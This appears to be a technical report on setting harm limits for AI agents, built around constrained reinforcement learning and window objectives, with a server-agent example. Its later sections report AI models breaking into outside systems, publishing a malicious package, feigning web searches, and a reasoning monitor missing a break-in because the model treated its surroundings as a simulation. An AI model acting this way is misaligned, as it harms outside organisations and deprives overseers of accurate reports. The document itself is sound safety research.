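The bound requires a weakly communicating set of models with a single worst case. It also requires either that the test can distinguish every other model from the worst case or that the worst-case policy keeps visiting every state. The bound is on expected loss, so individual runs can lose more.

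The benchmark is the best average in the worst model, so in a better model the policy can offset early harm by later beating the benchmark. Suppose the best policy in the worst model still causes 0.005 units of harm an hour, while the true model permits a harmless policy. A learner that causes 1,000 units of harm at the start and none afterwards overtakes the benchmark after about 23 years, and its transient value in that model is plus infinity. A designer who wants to limit early harm in every plausible model therefore needs a separate bound on the total harm up to each finite step.

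### Unsafe episodes that safe ones cancel

Violation as defined above is a signed sum, so harm above the limit in one stretch can be cancelled by harm below it in another. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) drew attention to this cancellation of errors for learners that work in episodes of fixed length and may change their policy after each one. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a learner that alternates between unsafe policies and ones safer than required can have zero regret and still be unsafe in every other episode.

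They replace the signed sum with one that counts only positive violations:

strong violation = [H₁ − C]₊ + [H₂ − C]₊ + … + [H_K − C]₊.

H is the policy's expected harm in an episode, C is the cap per episode, K is the number of episodes, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The table compares three learners over 1,000 episodes of 100 hours each (11.4 years in total), with a cap of one incident per episode.

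| Incidents per episode | Total incidents | Signed violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every episode | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 in turn | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 100 in every hundredth episode, 0 in the others | 1,000 | 0 | 990 |

All three cause the same number of incidents, so the signed sum measures total harm accurately. It does not measure how concentrated the harm is, which matters to a hospital or repair team that can handle only one incident at a time.

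Episode length therefore works like window length. With 10,000-hour episodes, the third learner would have a strong violation of 0. With one-hour episodes, the first learner's strong violation would be 990 if its incident always came at the same point in the cycle. The definition also uses expected harm, so an episode with unusually bad luck doesn't count.

Unlike a bound on signed violation, a bound on strong violation limits how many episodes can exceed the cap by a given amount. If strong violation over K episodes is at most √K, then at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the cap by ε or more. Over 10,000 episodes, for example, at most 200 can exceed it by half an incident or more.

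### Damping the swings

Many practical methods for constrained learning are primal-dual. They train the policy to maximise reward minus harm multiplied by a penalty weight. The weight rises when the policy causes more harm than the cap allows and falls when it causes less. A low weight produces an unsafe policy, which raises the weight until the policy is safer than the cap requires, and the weight then drops again. The average over all the policies approaches the optimum, but the individual policies can swing around it indefinitely.

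Müller and colleagues add two terms that damp these swings. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. The other shrinks the price a little at each update:

new price = (1 − ητ) · price + η · (harm − cap),

where η is the step size, τ sets the strength of the damping, and the price can't go below zero or above a set maximum.

One experiment compared the plain and damped learners on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps. The problems put reward and safety in conflict, since otherwise both learners would have satisfied the constraint easily. The plain learner kept breaking the constraint throughout the run, and changing its step size affected how fast it oscillated but not how far. The damped learner settled on a safe policy that was close to optimal, and its strong violation grew sublinearly. The plain learner scored better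 on signed violation, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen the less safe method.

The experiment is small, with one constraint and five runs per method. Müller and colleagues tried six settings for each method and reported the best. With the settings from their theorem, the damped version needed many episodes before it showed any benefit.

The theorem itself gives a strong violation of order K^0.93, the first sublinear rate for a primal-dual method. With a constant of 1, the total violation is about 5,250 after 10,000 episodes, and the average per episode takes more than 10²⁸ episodes to fall to 0.01. Methods based on linear programming reach √K but need more computation on large models. This gap may have closed. The reference list of *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) includes a paper by Stradi, Germano and colleagues on a policy-optimisation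 method, with "optimal strong regret and violation" in its title.

### Learning within the cap

A learner that knows nothing about its environment can't avoid violations entirely. Müller and colleagues point out that it can't know an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. Guarantees of little or no violation therefore need extra information, usually a policy that is safe from the start and stays below the cap by a margin γ, called the slack.

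The learner in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) must be given a safe policy and its slack γ, or a lower bound on the slack. It repeats the safe policy until its estimates are accurate enough, then tries to improve on it. The paper's example is a race car, whose safe policy is to drive slowly and stay well inside the track. With this approach, the strong violation is of order √K. But the first phase can be long, because its length grows as 1/γ². For a model with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and a slack of 1 out of a possible 5, the paper's formula gives 312,500 episodes before constants and logarithms. Halving the slack would quadruple that number.

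Another approach is to mix the policies. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), the learner combines its current policy with a baseline, and the reward it loses this way is at most the length of an episode times the sum of the baseline's weights. A short calculation shows how large the weight has to be. Suppose the baseline causes c − γ harm an hour and the new policy at most U. Choosing the baseline with probability λ keeps the expected harm within the cap if

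λ ≥ (U − c) / (U − c + γ).

With a cap of 0.01 and a slack of 0.005, a learner that can't yet rule out an incident every hour has U = 1 and must use the baseline in 99.5 percent of episodes. Once U falls to 0.02, that share drops to 67 percent. This keeps the expected harm within the cap in every episode, but while U = 1, one episode in 200 could still have an incident every hour.

The designer can also give the learner a tighter cap than the real one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this when the learner must satisfy the constraint strictly. Suppose that after t hours a learner's total harm exceeds what its cap allows by at most √t incidents. With a cap of 0.009 instead of 0.01, its harm after a million hours is at most 9,000 + 1,000 = 10,000 incidents, exactly the real allowance, so its violation is zero. Before then it can exceed the real allowance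 by up to √t − 0.001t, which peaks at 250 incidents after 250,000 hours, or 28 years. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) accordingly treats zero cumulative violation and safety in every episode as different requirements.

Tightening the cap most at the start keeps the excess bounded at all times. If a harmless policy exists, the designer can set the cap to 0 for the first 2,500 hours and then raise it gradually towards 0.01, keeping it 1/(2√t) below 0.01 at hour t. The excess reaches at most 50 − 25 = 25 incidents by hour 2,500. After that, the accumulated margin below the real cap grows as fast as the learner's bound, so the excess never goes higher. In general, the excess is at most 1/(4γ), where γ is now the gap between the cap and the lowest average harm that any policy can achieve.

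Even this calculation depends heavily on the learner's constant. If the excess is at most 10·√t instead of √t, the ceiling rises 100-fold to 2,500 incidents. If the constant is 10,000, the size of the factor S²A in the 50-state example, the ceiling is 2.5 billion incidents.

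## Writing a harm limit for an AI system

A designer who writes a harm limit has to decide what counts as harm, which harms to forbid, how much of the rest to allow, how to treat useful output, and when the counting starts. This order is sensible because each decision narrows the next. The example here is an AI agent that looks after a company's servers. It takes one step an hour, the cap is c = 0.01, and the company expects to use it for six months, or 4,380 steps.

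### Score harm by itself

For this agent, an incident is a mistake that takes a member of staff about an hour to repair, such as shutting down the wrong program. A mistake that takes five hours to repair scores 5. The cap therefore allows one hour of repair work for every hundred hours of operation, or about 44 hours in six months.

The score never goes below zero, and completed tasks go into a separate score, so that useful work can't offset an incident.

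Repair time is a rough measure, but two people who look at the same incident will usually agree on it, and they are less likely to agree on a rating from "minor" to "serious". It doesn't account for who is harmed, so all 44 hours could fall on one customer. A monitor can track a separate window for each customer with little computation, even though computing a policy for many caps at once takes a lot.

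### Forbid what nobody can repair

The agent could cause harm that cannot be repaired, for example by leaking customer records, deleting data that has no backup, or breaking into another organisation's systems. A window objective permits any harm that is followed by enough clean steps, even though those steps cannot make leaked records private again.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the term safety envelope for a limit of this kind. Some states are unacceptable whatever the agent's goals, and the agent meets the limit only if it can't reach them under any policy it might generate. The condition covers every possible policy because a designer rarely knows in advance what plan an AI agent will produce. A separate guarantee, a bound on regret, covers how well the agent performs.

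If every action carries a small risk of a forbidden event, the ban has to become a limit on the event's probability. Suppose the company accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 over six months, which is about 2.3 in 100 million per hour. Showing by testing alone that the agent stays below that rate, with 95 percent confidence, would take 131 million hours without a forbidden event, or 15,000 years for one agent. It is better to remove the agent's means of causing the event, by giving its account no permission to delete backups and its network no route to other organisations. These measures work whatever policy the agent follows.

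### Choose the window from two numbers

Harm that people can repair gets a direct fixed window, DirFix(ℓ), which binds from the first step. The designer needs two numbers to set ℓ. One is M, the largest harm the company can tolerate from a single event or an unbroken burst. DirFix(ℓ) permits up to ℓ·c, so ℓ·c must not exceed M. The other is R, the number of hours that staff need to notice a fault and stop the agent. A fault that causes harm h every hour does R·h of damage before anyone stops it, and if ℓ·c is smaller than that, an ordinary fault breaks the objective even when staff respond as planned. So

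R·h ≤ ℓ·c ≤ M.

The table shows the shortest window that leaves room for a fault causing one incident an hour.

| Time to stop the agent | Shortest ℓ | Largest single event allowed | Most incidents in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 1 | 44 |
| 4 hours | 400 hours | 4 | 47 |
| 16 hours (overnight) | 1,600 hours | 16 | 59 |
| 72 hours (a long weekend) | 7,200 hours | 72 | 115 |

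With a long weekend's delay, the window is longer than the agent's service life. The long-run average harm is the same in every row, but the permitted burst grows in proportion to the delay.

Suppose the company can handle five hours of repair work at once and has staff on call who can stop the agent within four hours. Then ℓ must lie between 400 and 500. The company chooses 500, about three weeks, which allows for one late response. If nobody were on call at night, no window length would satisfy both conditions, and the company would have to pay for a night shift, switch the agent off in the evening, or install an automatic stop.

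Noticing a fault can take much longer than fixing it. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that an early version of one of its Claude models had broken into outside systems in January, about 5,000 hours before. No useful window is that long. When staff find old harm, they should correct the log, which may show that the limit was breached, and also add the harm to the current window. Otherwise the harm would not affect what the agent may do now, because its window closed months ago.

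The limit also needs a stated probability, because an agent with some risk in every hour can always have a run of bad luck. Queueing theory gives the figure if incidents are independent. An incident is like a customer who needs 100 hours of service, and a window is open as long as the server is busy. Let ρ be 100 times the hourly probability of an incident. The chance that a window collects exactly n incidents before it closes is

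e^(−ρn) · (ρn)^(n−1) / n!,

and a window breaks DirFix(500) if it collects six or more. An agent that causes incidents at half the cap, with probability 0.005 an hour, has about a 40 percent chance of a breach in six months. At a fifth of the cap the chance is about 1 percent, and at a tenth it is 0.03 percent. The company accepts 1 percent, so it needs an agent that averages at most 0.002 incidents an hour, or about nine in six months.

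These figures are too low if incidents share a cause. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits on the probability that an agent violates a security policy when some checks, such as a detector of personal data, can fail. The limits hold however the failures are correlated, so a similar bound for windows would be a safer basis for the 1 percent.

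### Leave the long-run average to output

A long-run average suits the agent's output because a slow first week matters little over six months. It also keeps the computation manageable. To combine the two objectives, the designer adds the age of the open window and the harm in it to the model's state. With ℓ = 500 and harm counted in whole incidents, there are at most 1,501 combinations of age and harm, so a 50-state model grows to about 75,000 states. The designer deletes the states from which the agent can't be sure of closing every window in time, and a standard solver then finds the policy with the highest average output on the rest. If every state carries some risk, this deletes all of them, and the solver has to use the 1 percent limit instead.

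Gaba and Guha show that a policy combining a window guarantee with a high expected value needs to switch to its safe mode only once, though the guarantee applies only from some later point on. A single switch is easy to review because the reviewer checks only one fallback mode and one condition for entering it.

### Start the clock before release

The limit should apply from the first run in which the model can use tools, including tests. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, all during cybersecurity evaluations of a kind it regularly runs before release. A limit that applied only from release would not have counted any of them. Harm that an agent does while it is still learning should count for the same reason.

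A model is rarely in service long enough for its long-run average to be a useful measure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) studies four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026, or roughly one new version every two months (1,500 hours). An older version may stay available for longer, but the policy with 1,000 early incidents needs 100,000 hours to bring its average down to the cap. After six months (4,380 hours), its average is still 0.23 incidents per hour, 23 times the cap.

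If every version counts as a new run, every version can begin with its own burst of incidents. Suppose a company replaces its model every 1,500 hours and each version causes 1,000 incidents at the start. Its customers then suffer an average of 0.67 incidents an hour for as long as this continues. Each version, judged separately, could still have met the long-run cap if it had kept running. The sequence of versions fails the cap only if it counts as a single run.

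A direct window has a milder version of this weakness. Each restart with an empty window allows the agent up to five more incidents. A new version every two months would raise the yearly maximum from 92 incidents to about 117. The maximum is much higher if the window restarts with every working session. Many agents start afresh with each task, and the evaluation runs in Anthropic's report lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An agent that gets a new window every day could cause five incidents a day, or 1,825 a year, without breaking DirFix(500).

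The window therefore belongs to the deployment. The age of the open window and the harm in it carry over from one session to the next, and from one model version to the next. The earlier harm counts against a new version that didn't cause it because the limit protects people, who are no better off when the harm comes from two models instead of one. The clock should also stop while the agent is off. Otherwise the company could clear the record by switching a faulty agent off for three weeks and restarting it with the same fault.

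A fleet of copies needs its own window as well as one for each copy. If a thousand copies share a fault and each has only its own window, they can cause 5,000 incidents in five hours without a breach. Suppose the company can cope with 50 incidents from one fault, staff take four hours to stop the agents, and the fault can cause one incident per copy per hour. The company should then start with 12 copies, which limits the damage to 48 incidents, and add more only when these have a good record.

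### What guides the agent after a breach

Once an agent breaches DirFix(500), it fails the objective whether it stops causing harm after its sixth incident or continues for months. Training a policy on that objective alone therefore does not reward it for avoiding further harm after a breach.

The usual response is to add Fix(500) as a recovery objective. Because Fix(500) is prefix-independent, a run can still meet it after any breach. One of Gaba's algorithms uses this property to let a policy discard its history and switch to new behaviour. For the server agent, the new behaviour is a cautious mode in which it only reads data and asks staff before it changes anything.

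Fix(500) by itself is too weak, because an agent that causes an incident every hour until hour 4,000 and then stops also meets it. A monitor can distinguish this agent from one that stops after six incidents by opening a new window after each breach and counting the breaches. The agent that stops after six incidents has one breach, and the agent that continues to hour 4,000 has 666. The company in the example moves the agent to the cautious mode after the first breach and withdraws it after the second. Staff decide when the agent returns to normal work, because each new window gives it a new allowance of harm.

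### How verification work would state the limit

Dalrymple and colleagues do not say what form the safety specification should take. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopts their approach among others, and describes the approach's aim as building systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification, either with certainty or with a known probability.

According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most of the work on agents built on large language models (LLMs) uses temporal logic, which makes statements about sequences of states. One of the survey's examples forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not proved its identity. Another requires the agent to check a tool's output immediately after every call. Both rules apply from the first step. Because LLM agents behave randomly, the survey treats their safety as probabilistic,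 and it mentions ProbGuard, a tool that limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

The server agent's specification can be written in this language. In the table, G means "at every step", F means "at some step", and P means "with probability". A state is "overdue" when its oldest window has reached 500 hours without closing.

| Part of the limit | Formula | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | G ¬irreversible | Every run the model allows, enforced through permissions |
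| Window | P≥0.99 [G ¬overdue], for 4,380 steps | The six months of service |
| Recovery | F G ¬overdue, with a new window after each breach | Behaviour after a breach |
| Output | Maximise the long-run average of completed tasks | Policies that meet the rows above |

The window row requires the agent to have a high enough probability of avoiding a set of states. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, note that most existing methods for computing safe policies handle only requirements of this form. Their own method covers a larger part of PCTL, a logic that can express probability requirements on more complicated patterns of behaviour. A window doesn't need the larger part if the model's state records the open window.

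The table combines an absolute rule, a probabilistic rule and an average. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists the design of a specification language for both absolute and statistical definitions of safety as an open research question. Until such a language exists, a designer has to check the rows with different tools, and proving one row does not prove the others.

### Four runs to test the draft

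Four runs that meet the long-run cap of 0.01 all fail the draft.

| Run | Running total never below 0? | Draft fails at | Which part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 incidents in the first 1,000 hours, then none | No | Hour 6 | Window |
| Incidents at square-numbered hours (1, 4, 9, …) | No | Hour 36 | Window |
| 4,000 clean hours, then 40 incidents in a row | Yes | Hour 4,006 | Window |
| One event with a harm of 10,000 at hour 100, and nothing else | No | Hour 100 | Ban if nobody can repair it, window otherwise |

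In the first three runs, the breach becomes certain at the sixth incident, because a window allows at most five. The third run's running total reaches 40 by hour 4,000 and then falls by 39.6, so a rule requiring only that the total never drop below zero would have accepted that run.

In the second run, the gaps between incidents grow, and every window that opens at hour 2,304 or later closes within 500 hours. An agent that started with gaps of that size, 97 hours or more, would pass the draft and still cause incidents forever. This is intended, since the cap allows one incident every hundred hours. A company that wants a maximum for the whole service life has to add a counter of the kind described earlier.

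### What published averages leave out

Some AI developers now publish rates of misbehaviour, usually averaged over many conversations or runs. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and report them as rates per 100,000 turns of conversation. The rate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 35.2 in GPT-5.4. That would meet a cap of one in a thousand. Over ten million turns it amounts to 3,520 cases, and the rate would be the same if all of them happened on the first day.

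Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within a single deployment than between versions, although changes to the system's instructions during the deployment may explain part of this. A window on the daily count would catch a bad day that the average smooths out.

Rare events are harder still. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. If conversations are independent, it has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such failure.

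OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of runs, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs, and that many of them came from deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That break-in would hardly change an average over tens of millions of runs.

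Anthropic's search for its own incidents has the same proportions. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and found the four break-ins and nothing else as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. In one break-in, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that the model had published. If a designer had capped average harm at 0.01 per transcript, the cap would have allowed 4.81 million units of harm in total, and each break-in could have been as bad as 1.2 million ordinary incidents. Under a ban on entering other organisations' systems, a single break-in is a violation, however many harmless transcripts surround it.

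### Errors that no window repairs

A window objective counts only recorded harm. If the server company's monitor misses half of all incidents, the 48 that DirFix(500) permits in six months are really 96. A designer who knows the miss rate can correct for it by halving both the cap and the largest event allowed. But misses are seldom spread evenly. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the break-in that concerned it most, by Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify its surroundings as a simulation, so the monitor recorded no real harm. With every step given a harm score of 0, that run would have met every objective in this report, including the ban.

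The same incidents also involved a wrong world model. The evaluations assumed that Claude had no internet access, and its instructions said so, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A proof that the agent could do no harm in the closed environment would have been correct, but it would not have applied to the environment the agent was actually in.

Smaller errors in the model can be nearly as damaging. Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing measurements from real use. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the rate they then found. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the server company made an error of the same size, an agent with an estimated rate of 0.002 incidents an hour would cause 0.042, four times the cap. The window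 couldn't prevent this, but the company would notice it, since the sixth incident would come after about six days on average. The company would get no such warning about harm outside the score. It should therefore take its harm score from records that the agent doesn't write and can't edit, such as repair requests, network logs and complaints from the people affected.
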